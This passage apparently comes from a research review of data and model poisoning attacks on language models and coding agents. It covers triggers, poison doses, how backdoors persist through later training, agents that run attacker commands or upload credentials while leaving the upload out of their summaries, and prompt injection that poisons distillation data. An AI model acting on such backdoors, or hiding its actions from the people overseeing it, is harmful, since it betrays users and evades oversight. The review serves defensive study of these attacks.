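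Poisoning can also make a model recommend packages that aren't malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a cloud company could poison a model to favour its own libraries over a competitor's. A security scanner would not flag the code, because it would be safe.

### Scam addresses in generated code

Web addresses in generated code are more direct evidence that commercial models reproduce harmful content from their training data. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) collected 28,570 pages that still opened from sites listed in scam databases. They had language models read these pages and write ordinary programming requests related to their content. They gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, without web search, and checked every address in the resulting code with three services that detect malicious sites. On average, 4.24% of the programs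 contained at least one malicious address.

The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Depending on the model, between 12.9% and 47.3% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.

Neither result estimates how often programmers receive such code, because the first set of requests came from scam pages, many about cryptocurrency, and the second contained only requests that had already caused four models to fail. A programmer who wants to sort a list faces a much smaller risk. The models had no access to the web, though, so they must have learned most of these addresses in training. Chen, Saba and colleagues also found addresses that weren't in the scam databases they had started from, and the maintainers of one major database confirmed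 62 of them and added them. A developer who had filtered training data against those databases would therefore have missed some of the scams.

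## What changes when the model's output is executed as a command?

A programmer who gets code from a chatbot can read it before running it. An *agent* is a language model connected to a program that acts on the model's output, for example by editing files, running commands or sending data over the internet. But if that program runs commands without asking the user first, an attacker who can make the model produce a certain command doesn't need anyone to accept it.

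### How an agent acts

The surrounding program gives the model a list of *tools*. Each tool has a name and a specification of the inputs it takes, so a search tool might take a word and the name of a folder. At every step, the model produces either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a structured output that names one tool and supplies its inputs. The program checks that the call fits the specification, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Syros and colleagues write this loop as follows, where *c*ₖ is everything in the model's input at step *k*:

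*a*ₖ = *f*(*c*ₖ): the model *f* chooses an action

*o*ₖ = *E*(*a*ₖ): the program *E* runs it and gets a result

*c*ₖ₊₁ = *c*ₖ ⊕ (*a*ₖ, *o*ₖ): the action and its result join the input for the next step

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the spelling of "porridge" on a website. The model calls a search tool and receives a list of twelve files. It then calls an editing tool once for each file, so the program runs 13 calls in response to one sentence from the user. The model finishes with a message that the work is done.

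The program checks only the form of a call, so a call that deletes all twelve files would also pass. The attacker needs the call to be well formed, since the program would reject it otherwise. The agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. Syros and colleagues note that these are often the same as the user's, so an agent on a programmer's laptop may be able to read saved passwords and send them to a stranger. An agent that could reach only a copy of the website and had no internet access could at worst ruin the copy.

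Users may review each call before it runs, but in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) expect that as the agent keeps getting things right, people will switch to automatic approval and read only its closing summary. The paper doesn't measure this shift, though it seems plausible after a user has approved many harmless calls.

The researchers tested whether the summary would reveal an attack. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to add a second tool call, which uploads the user's login details, once the date in the model's input reached a chosen year. With the most predictable output setting, the poisoned models made this call for at least 99.6% of requests with such a date, nearly always alongside the call the user wanted. None of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed an unpoisoned model the same call and its result, it mentioned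 the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the poisoned models must have learned to leave it out. They learned this without being rewarded for it, because the poisoned training examples kept the replies from the clean originals, in which there was no upload to mention.

### A command learned from web text

The attacker in *SilentCall* trains and publishes the model. Hu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only get text into the pretraining data. Their payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model has to learn only this one fixed command, and the attacker can change the script at any time, even after the agent is in use.

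Hu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned 0.1%, roughly 500,000 short documents on subjects such as networks and databases. All later training used clean data and consisted of instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples (nearly half about command-line work), preference tuning on about 9,400 pairs about safety, and practice on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

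The table shows how often the finished models produced the command, with the lowest and highest of three training runs in brackets. The two triggers were a file path containing a certain company's name and a rare string in a block of text attached to the request.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
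| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

The single-attempt rate better estimates the risk to one user who makes one request. The rate over 32 attempts is more suitable for a company where many people send similar requests, or for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. The choice matters most for the weaker attacks. With the file path, the smallest model's rate is 0.7% for a single attempt and 13.1% over 32 attempts.

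Repeated attempts don't help the attacker equally with every request. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, about 44% would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. The measured share was 10.5%, so some requests and some training runs must have been far more susceptible than others.

Clean training didn't remove the backdoor, and instruction tuning made the model produce the command more often. After pretraining, the largest model produced it at least once for an average of 30.2% of the requests with a file path, though the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after the practice tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the chat format of the requests, which the pretrained model hadn't yet learned. Once it could answer requests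 with commands, it could also use what it had learned from the poisoned data. The clean examples presumably contained the trigger rarely or never, so training on them did little to weaken the association.

Average success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same corpus, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the increase. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but three models with at most 4 billion weights are weak evidence for that prediction. With the file path, the smallest model's best result was also higher than the middle model's worst. In a separate single run, a model with 1.7 billion weights reached 20.8% with the rare string, about twice the average for the largest model, despite a lower poison rate and a smaller corpus.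 The effect of size may well be real, but chance differences between runs are also large.

### Was it the path or the request?

Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, which may partly explain why the file path seems far more dangerous than the rare string. The file path appeared in requests to set something up, and one published example mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as listing recently changed files.

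For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded tasks about downloading, installing or setting up software, because these might set off the command by themselves. For the file path, they don't report giving the agent the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. Clean models never produced the command, so the attacker's web address must have come from the poison. But the poisoned models may have learned to use that address for setup requests in general. The low false-trigger rate doesn't rule this out, because it comes from tests without setup requests.

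In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared triggers more fairly, using poisoned examples of web browsing. They hid one of two 100-token texts in the same kinds of web page, either a natural-looking description or a series of random identifiers. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the agent leaked the user's goal in 98.2% of tasks with the natural text and 8.4% with the random one. Natural wording therefore seems easier to learn as a trigger, although the attacker still had to insert the text in both cases.

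### Stating a rule or showing a dialogue

The results in the table come from documents that state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. One is a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentions in passing that a certain location now requires the attacker's command as an installation step. Hu and colleagues also tried documents written as dialogues, in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command.

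Models learned the command much less well from the dialogues than from stated rules, even though the dialogues look more like an agent's later work. With the file path, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 3.2% of requests after training on dialogues, compared with 92.7% after training on stated rules. With the rare string, the dialogues had almost no effect.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a dialogue teaches a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule is more like a fact, which the model can apply in any format. The results fit this explanation but hardly test it, because the models trained on dialogues averaged at most 3.8% at every stage, so they never had a strong pattern for later training to overwrite.

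The rule documents and dialogues also differed in other ways that may have affected the comparison. The rule documents came in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20, and variety may help a model to generalise. The dialogues used 32 public chat formats but never the one the finished agent would use, because the researchers assumed the attacker couldn't know it. An attacker who guessed the right format might do better with dialogues than this experiment suggests.

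### A poisoned model for download

Hu and colleagues measured success by searching the model's output for the command. They didn't run it, though a second model judged that at least 93.7% of a sample of these commands would have worked. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues had real agent programs run the tool calls and counted an attack as successful only if the call had its intended effect.

Their attack is model poisoning, however, so the attacker has much more power than in Hu and colleagues' attack and publishes a finished model for others to download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts such attacks with ordinary malware, because a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and doesn't need to contain malicious code.

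Syros and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open models that had already been through extensive training, and about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved. They poisoned copies of some solutions by inserting a rare keyword into the result of a tool call and adding the attacker's call to the model's next step. They paired each poisoned copy with a matching copy without the keyword, in which the model carried on with its work. From these pairs, the model learned to react to the keyword and not to its surroundings.

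The poison rates were 25% and 50%, measured against the number of clean solutions. Because the twins add to the total, the higher rate means that a quarter of all training examples were poisoned:

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 25%

Of the three payloads tested, one deleted the files the agent was working on, another sent the attacker a record of every command run on the machine, and the third let the attacker connect to the machine and control it. For the main tests, the keyword was hidden in five public code repositories and the agent was given innocent tasks, such as summarising a repository or listing its test files.

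At the 50% poison rate, between 84.1% and 94.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the payload. At 25%, the range was 32.7% to 63.4%. These figures exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the keyword. On tasks similar to the training examples, at least 85.9% of attacks succeeded even at the 25% rate, so testing only on such tasks would have greatly overstated the attack's reliability at that rate. The 9-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently more vulnerable than the smaller one.

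The poisoned solutions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, but the backdoor also worked in two other agent programs. For the payload that records commands, the attack's success rate on the smaller model was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in an open-source program called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. On the larger model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%, respectively. Syros and colleagues attribute the lower rates in Codex to its command format, which didn't appear in the poisoned examples.

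An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one program. In another experiment, the models learned to act only if the keyword appeared and the list of tools included one specific to Claude Code. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. When the researchers removed that tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded. A person who tested such a model in the wrong program would not find the backdoor, even if they knew the keyword.

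### Ability lost and regained

Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues then trained them further on clean tasks that a program could check, using 12 rounds for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. They measured coding ability on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public code repositories.

| Model | Test | Original | After poisoning | After further training |
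|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The further training did not remove the backdoor. Attack success rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. The 96.2% was the highest figure in the main results.

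Syros and colleagues conclude that the training recovered most or all of the lost ability. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger one regained almost nothing on these scores. Its recovery appears only when the researchers exclude tasks on which the agent ran out of time. On that measure, its TerminalBench-Lite score rose to 57.8%, compared with 51.3% for the original. Excluding those tasks helps show why the model failed, but a user would still notice that the agent often doesn't finish.

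It's also unclear how much of the initial loss was due to the poison. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which clean fine-tuning of similar models lowered their coding scores by about five points, roughly the size of the drops here. Pallakonda and colleagues checked for this by training a comparison model on clean data alone. Their poisoned 8-billion-weight models scored 6 to 8 points lower on one test of tool use, but the clean model fell by a similar amount, so poison wasn't the cause. It's similarly unclear what caused the smaller *Kerkoporta* model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite, because the original model didn't receive the further training. An attacker could still advertise the improvement, which might persuade people to download the model.

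### The keyword in the model's reasoning

The models in *Kerkoporta* write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned examples, this reasoning included a remark about the keyword before the attacker's call and another acknowledging the call afterwards. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the training examples, the attack's success rate on the five unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one.

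On tasks that resembled the training examples, the smaller model's success rate also fell, from 85.9% to 1.6%. The larger model still succeeded in 60.9% of cases, so it could connect the keyword with the payload without spelling out the connection, but it couldn't do this on unfamiliar tasks. Writing the keyword down may have helped by splitting the behaviour into two easier steps, noticing the keyword and then making the call.

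*SilentCall* seems to contradict this finding, because its attack almost always worked even though its poisoned examples had no added remarks about the trigger. But Pallakonda and colleagues tested their models on requests from the same collection as the training examples, and on such requests the larger *Kerkoporta* model also did fairly well without the remarks. The *SilentCall* trigger was also easier to find, because the date always appeared in the instructions at the start of the conversation, while the *Kerkoporta* keyword could appear in any tool result in the middle of a long task.

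Remarks about a secret keyword are a serious drawback for an attacker, because anyone who reads the model's reasoning can see them. Future attacks may avoid this drawback. Syros and colleagues cite Severi and colleagues (2026), who poisoned a model in stages until it produced the attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless. Syros and colleagues think the same method might work for coding agents, but they haven't tried it.

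### What do these experiments show about real products?

*Kerkoporta* used Claude Code and Codex only to run the tool calls of poisoned Qwen models. Its results therefore don't show that the models Anthropic and OpenAI supply with these programs have a backdoor, or that an outsider could give them one. The people at risk, as in *SilentCall*, are those who download a modified model from a stranger and let it run commands. The evidence for this risk is strong, since the attack in *Kerkoporta* worked with widely used programs, on real repositories, and with models small enough for an ordinary computer.

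Hu and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to companies that train their own models, because the attacker only has to publish text. But their agents were very weak. Once fully trained, the largest poisoned models exactly matched the reference command on only 11.5% of ordinary test tasks, about the same as an unpoisoned model. The tests also stopped after one response, so they don't show what would happen over a long task in which the agent reads results and changes its plans.

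The amount of poison is also a problem. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% would mean ten billion poisoned tokens, or about 50 million documents of the kind Hu and colleagues used. Anthropic has criticised earlier pretraining studies for assuming that attackers control a fixed percentage of the data, because for large models this implies more poisoned text than is likely to exist. The 92.7% therefore can't serve as an estimate for a commercial agent, even if larger models turn out to be more vulnerable.

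Boisvert and colleagues studied an attacker whose position lies between these two. Developers often train a small agent on records of a larger agent's work, and an outsider could supply some of those records. With 200 poisoned records among about 4,000, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights leaked user data in about 99.7% of test tasks, while a model with 3 billion did so in 47.0%. The rate did not rise with size beyond 7 billion weights, but it was already too close to 100% to rise much.

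The outsider may not need to supply the records. Boisvert and colleagues also planted hidden instructions in web pages and tool results that the larger agent read while producing them. The larger agent sometimes followed these instructions, and its mistakes became training examples for the smaller agent. This training raised the rate at which the smaller agent followed the same planted instructions from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to 91.7% in web tasks. Prompt injection against the larger agent had therefore poisoned the smaller agent's training data without any access to the developer's dataset. The method requires the larger agent to visit a page the attacker controls, which is more likely when developers let their agents explore the open web.

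None of these studies trained a large model on poisoned web text and then ran it in a real agent program, which would test the threat to commercial products more directly. Cost is one obvious reason. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model a single time took 4.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would be 100 times the size of theirs.

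## How much poisoned data is needed, and does later training remove it?

Poisoning 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training corpus would take ten billion tokens, more than most attackers could supply. An attacker needs that much only if clean data dilutes the poison, so that a larger corpus requires more of it. Some experiments suggest that the required amount doesn't grow with the corpus, at least for simple aims. It also depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

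### Doses for sentiment and for code

Very little poisoned data can slant a model's answers about one topic. Yan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs in Alpaca's instruction data from 26 (0.05%) to 1,040 (2%). The share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 26% with 26 pairs, 40% with 52, and 44.5% with 520. Adding more poisoned pairs after that made no difference.

Yan and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the test requests. Some are for a plain fact and others are for Biden's main achievements, so a negative answer wouldn't fit. At the ceiling, Alpaca's answers were also as negative as those of the helper model that wrote the poisoned data.

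Code injection needed more poisoned data than sentiment steering. The extra line began to appear in Python programs at a poison rate of 0.5%, or 260 pairs, when 17.1% of answers contained it. With 520 pairs, 39.6% of answers contained it, and the effect levelled off at 1,040. The sentiment attack worked with 26 pairs, a tenth of the smallest number that worked for code. Yan and colleagues did not test fewer than 26, so the sentiment attack might have worked with even less data.

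Honest examples on the same subject explain part of this difference. Alpaca's original data contains 131 Python requests but only seven that mention Biden, so poisoned pairs about Python are mixed with more honest examples. In a further test, Yan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned pairs at 260 and varied the number of honest pairs on the same subject.

| Honest pairs on the subject | Poisoned share of all pairs on the subject | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the extra line |
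|---|---|---|---|
| None (seven for Biden) | 97–100% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| About 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| About 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| About 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| About 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The overall poison rate is 0.5% in every row, so it can't explain these differences. The share of negative answers about Biden falls roughly in line with the share of Biden pairs that are poisoned. Code injection drops off faster, and almost disappears once there are two clean Python pairs for every poisoned one. Even with no clean Python pairs, the injected line appeared in only 29.3% of answers, so clean pairs can't be the only reason code was harder to plant.

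Developers can take advantage of this by adding honest examples, but Yan and colleagues doubt that developers could cover every controversial topic. Covering the popular programming languages is much easier.

### Does the count or the percentage matter?

Yan and colleagues always used about 52,000 training pairs, so their results fit two different rules. If *n* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* is the number of all training examples:

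count rule: success depends on *n*

percentage rule: success depends on *n* ÷ *N*

Suppose 50 slanted pairs about porridge are enough to poison a dataset of 50,000. If the developer switches to a dataset of one million, the attacker still needs 50 pairs under the count rule but 1,000 under the percentage rule.

Researchers have to vary the amount of clean data to separate the two rules. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. Some of the smaller models trained on half or double the standard amount.

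The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

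Souly and colleagues got similar results with two other attacks. In the first, they continued pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to fulfil harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

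The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread across batches. Training updates a model's weights after each batch, and when Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the weights must be updated on poisoned examples a certain number of times for the attack to work. This would hardly hinder an attacker who publishes text on the web, because few of the poisoned documents would end up in the same batch.

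The count rule would make attacks on large commercial models much easier, but the percentage rule wouldn't necessarily rule them out. Since 250 documents were enough in 260 billion tokens, the same percentage of ten trillion tokens would be:

250 × (10 trillion ÷ 260 billion) ≈ 9,600 documents

One person could generate that many with a language model. But both estimates assume that the results hold for a corpus 38 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. They also apply to attacks that make a model produce gibberish, which may be easier to teach than slanted opinions or flawed code.

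Draganov and colleagues found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered when they steered sentiment in fine-tuning. They tried to make Gemma-3, an open Google model, favour Catholicism, and measured how often it named Catholicism when asked for a favourite. At a poison rate of 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with the result of Souly and colleagues, but they only doubled the size of the dataset, while Souly and colleagues increased theirs a hundredfold in fine-tuning. A poison rate of 40% is also far higher than most attackers could hope to achieve.

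The two findings may be compatible, because the clean data played a different role in each experiment. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that never appeared in the clean examples. The model learned nothing from those examples about how to respond to the trigger, so adding more of them did little to weaken the attack. The attack on Gemma-3 had no trigger, so clean and poisoned examples influenced the model's answers to the same kinds of request, and each clean example could counteract the poison a little.

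The Alpaca results fit this explanation. Honest pairs about Biden sharply weakened the attack, even though they made up at most 1% of the data, while tens of thousands of pairs on other subjects didn't prevent it. If the explanation is right, an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the examples relevant to the target behaviour. An attack on an obscure company would then roughly follow the count rule, since a larger dataset might contain hardly any more honest text about that company. For a famous politician, the amount of honest text would grow with the dataset, so the percentage rule would be a better guide. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly.

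*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can strengthen an attack, which complicates both rules. The attack was meant to make a model reply in German to a person with a particular name. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, didn't learn this at all from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, even when training lasted as long as it did on the largest mixture of poisoned and clean data. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the success rate was still at most 4.0%. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, could learn the behaviour without clean data, but this took about 50,000 poisoned examples.

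Adding clean examples made the attack work with far fewer poisoned ones. But with only 500 poisoned examples, adding a large amount of clean data weakened the attack again, as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one. A developer therefore can't assume that diluting a suspicious dataset makes it safer. The effect may depend on the number of clean and poisoned examples.

### From documents to tokens

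A count of documents can mislead too, because documents differ in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This is close to the 500,000 tokens in the lowest dose that Hu and colleagues used against agents. But their dose was split into 2,500 much shorter documents, their attack had a harder goal, and the agents produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. Similar doses can therefore have very different effects.

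For gibberish, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and lowered the poison rate in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The attack clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (420,000 tokens). The results agree well, even though Zhang and colleagues tested their models after instruction and preference tuning, and Souly and colleagues did so straight after pretraining.

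The agreement is little evidence about the dose needed for other aims. Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose only for gibberish, which they considered their most potent attack. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any further training, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data. The difference between the doses for sentiment and code in Alpaca suggests that the dose can vary a lot between aims, even in the same model and at the same training stage.

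### Are larger models easier to poison?

A larger model generally learns more from each example, which could make it more vulnerable to a few poisoned ones. But it might be less affected by examples that don't fit the rest of the data. Some evidence supports each effect, though more supports the first.

The main evidence that larger models resist poisoning is the code injection experiment by Yan and colleagues. They compared Alpaca models with 7 and 13 billion weights at a poison rate of 1%. Sentiment steering worked about equally well on both, but code injection was less effective on the larger model. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected by noise in the data, such as a line of code unrelated to the request. But size may not be the only cause, because they trained the smaller model for three passes through the data and the larger one for five, at half the learning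 rate.

They tested sentiment steering on models with up to 65 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation. The table shows how much more often each poisoned model gave negative responses than a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size (weights) | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.5 | 58.0 | 3.5 |
| 13 billion | 34.0 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 billion | 38.0 | 60.5 | 9.5 |
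| 65 billion | 40.0 | 67.0 | 12.5 |

For each of the three topics, the largest model changed about nine points more than the smallest. With 200 test requests per topic, chance could partly explain one such difference, but it is less likely to explain all three. The training method sometimes mattered more than size. When Yan and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the smallest model, negative answers about abortion rose by 22 points, compared with 3.5 here.

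Bowen and colleagues made a broader comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. As with the OpenAI models, they poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training examples and tested for bias against Joe Biden and for vulnerable code triggered by the year. A third aim was to make the models fulfil harmful requests. A language model scored the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then estimated how this learned score changes with size:

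learned score = constant + β × log(number of weights)

A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for bias against Biden and 0.024 for vulnerable code. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two trends were statistically significant. The trend for code wasn't, since a trend at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if size had no effect.

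The study neither confirms nor clearly contradicts the idea that larger models resist code injection. The payloads also differed, since Yan and colleagues used an irrelevant line, while Bowen and colleagues used a security flaw that formed part of the requested program. If larger models mainly leave out irrelevant additions, they would be less likely to leave out the flaw.

Gemma-2, an earlier family of Google models, was the exception. Its larger versions seemed less susceptible than its smaller ones, and Bowen and colleagues put the probability of this reverse trend at over 99% for bias against Biden, 96% for harmful requests and 64% for code. They don't know whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable, although the version with 2 billion weights was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the trend for larger models to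 be more susceptible was significant for all three aims after five passes, but leaving out the one exception after seeing the results was bound to make the trend look stronger.

Gemma-3 doesn't seem to share this exception. Draganov and colleagues tried to make Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters favour each of 30 public figures, and the attack worked for a larger proportion of the figures in the biggest model. They used a different attack, so the results for the two model families aren't directly comparable.

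Other comparisons found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability. In PoisonBench, which tested preference tuning, larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others. Zhang and colleagues found that vulnerability clearly increased with size for only one of their four attack aims, possibly because they trained their models on only about 5% of the full dataset.

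The effect of model size is also hard to isolate in pretraining, because developers usually train larger models on more text. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, larger models may have learned more from each poisoned document, while the additional clean text weakened the effect. The number of poisoned documents needed could have stayed constant because these two influences cancelled out. But halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference, so the amount of clean text can't have had much influence over the range tested.

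The result may also depend on when researchers test the models. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining, so comparing two model sizes partway through can give a different answer from comparing them at the end. However, the paper's scaling curves measure how well poisoned models predict clean text, so they describe general damage rather than how well a hidden behaviour works.

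### What survives later training?

An attacker who poisons web text needs the effect to survive instruction tuning and preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested this for attacks with four different aims, each at a poison rate of 0.1%. After pretraining, they tuned the models on clean data for helpfulness and safety. They considered an attack persistent if the tuned model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

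Three of the four attacks persisted through later training. The gibberish attack was the most reliable, working on up to 100% of test requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have detected the poisoning.

In the second attack, a trigger made the model repeat the text it had received, which could expose the private instructions a company gives its chatbot. Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with a handwritten request designed to extract the same text from a clean model. This was the attack to which larger models were more vulnerable. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more than the clean ones did, while the smallest leaked slightly less.

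The attack that didn't persist was meant to make the model fulfil harmful requests that contained a trigger. After tuning, the poisoned models were not consistently more likely to give unsafe answers than clean models. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, safety training failed to remove a backdoor, but the researchers had planted that backdoor by fine-tuning the model directly on a large amount of malicious data.

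One possible reason is that safety tuning teaches the model to refuse the requests this attack targets, whereas nothing in ordinary tuning teaches it not to write gibberish after an odd string. The poison still had some effect after tuning, because the trigger often made the models produce repetitive or incoherent text instead of a refusal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn to write a coherent harmful answer after such limited pretraining. A more capable model might therefore keep this backdoor.

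The fourth attack, which also persisted, made the model favour certain products and give false answers to factual questions, without using a trigger. It covered 50 product comparisons, such as between two brands of printer, and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured brands at random and always chose the wrong answer for the factual comparisons. They wrote 50 questions per comparison, used 40 in the poisoned documents and kept ten for testing.

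After tuning, the models' answers consistently favoured the attacker's choice. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model produced the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Of the four aims, this is the closest to sentiment steering, and anyone who asks about the subject could get the biased answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this attack by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, one for each side, so the result doesn't show how often users would notice a bias. Because the test questions concerned the same pairs as the poisoned documents, they also don't show whether a model that learned to prefer one printer brand to another would prefer that brand to a third.

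Manipulating a single belief might take much less poisoned data than 0.1% of the training set. That rate amounts to 100 million tokens, or about one million for each of the 100 comparisons if the researchers divided them evenly. An attacker who cares about only one product might need no more than one million, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a lower rate for this aim.

Souly and colleagues tested a different kind of later training, continued pretraining on clean text. They first trained the Pythia model on poisoned data until the trigger made it switch to German almost every time. During the clean training that followed, the success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. They tested only three distributions and draw no firm conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest. The clean training lasted between 1,700 and a few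 thousand steps. The model had completed 71,000 steps when the experiment began, which is half of its normal pretraining. The rest of the run might have removed the backdoor, or the decline might have levelled off.

Forgetting is a bigger problem for an attacker whose text appears only early in pretraining than for one whose poisoned documents are scattered through the whole corpus, since the model then keeps training on new ones until the end. Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through instruction or preference tuning, so 250 documents may not be enough to affect a finished chatbot. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues did survive all later training stages, but their main results came from a dose 200 times larger than their lowest.

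There is less evidence about how long a political slant lasts. Yan and colleagues tested Alpaca with no further training after the poisoned instruction tuning. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a slanted summariser further on clean data, it lost most of its bias, but that data taught it the same task again, so it could directly counteract the slant. Preference tuning for a chatbot might do the same if it includes balanced answers about the attacker's topic. If it doesn't mention the topic, the slant could survive for the same reason the gibberish did.

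## Can the poisoned data or the poisoned model be detected?

Later training may not remove a poisoned behaviour, so developers have to look for it. They can check when they acquire the data, before training, after training, and whenever the model produces an answer. Code usually gives them clearer evidence of poisoning than sentiment does, because a security flaw is a defect in almost any program, while a critical answer about a politician may be honest.

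### Records of where the data came from

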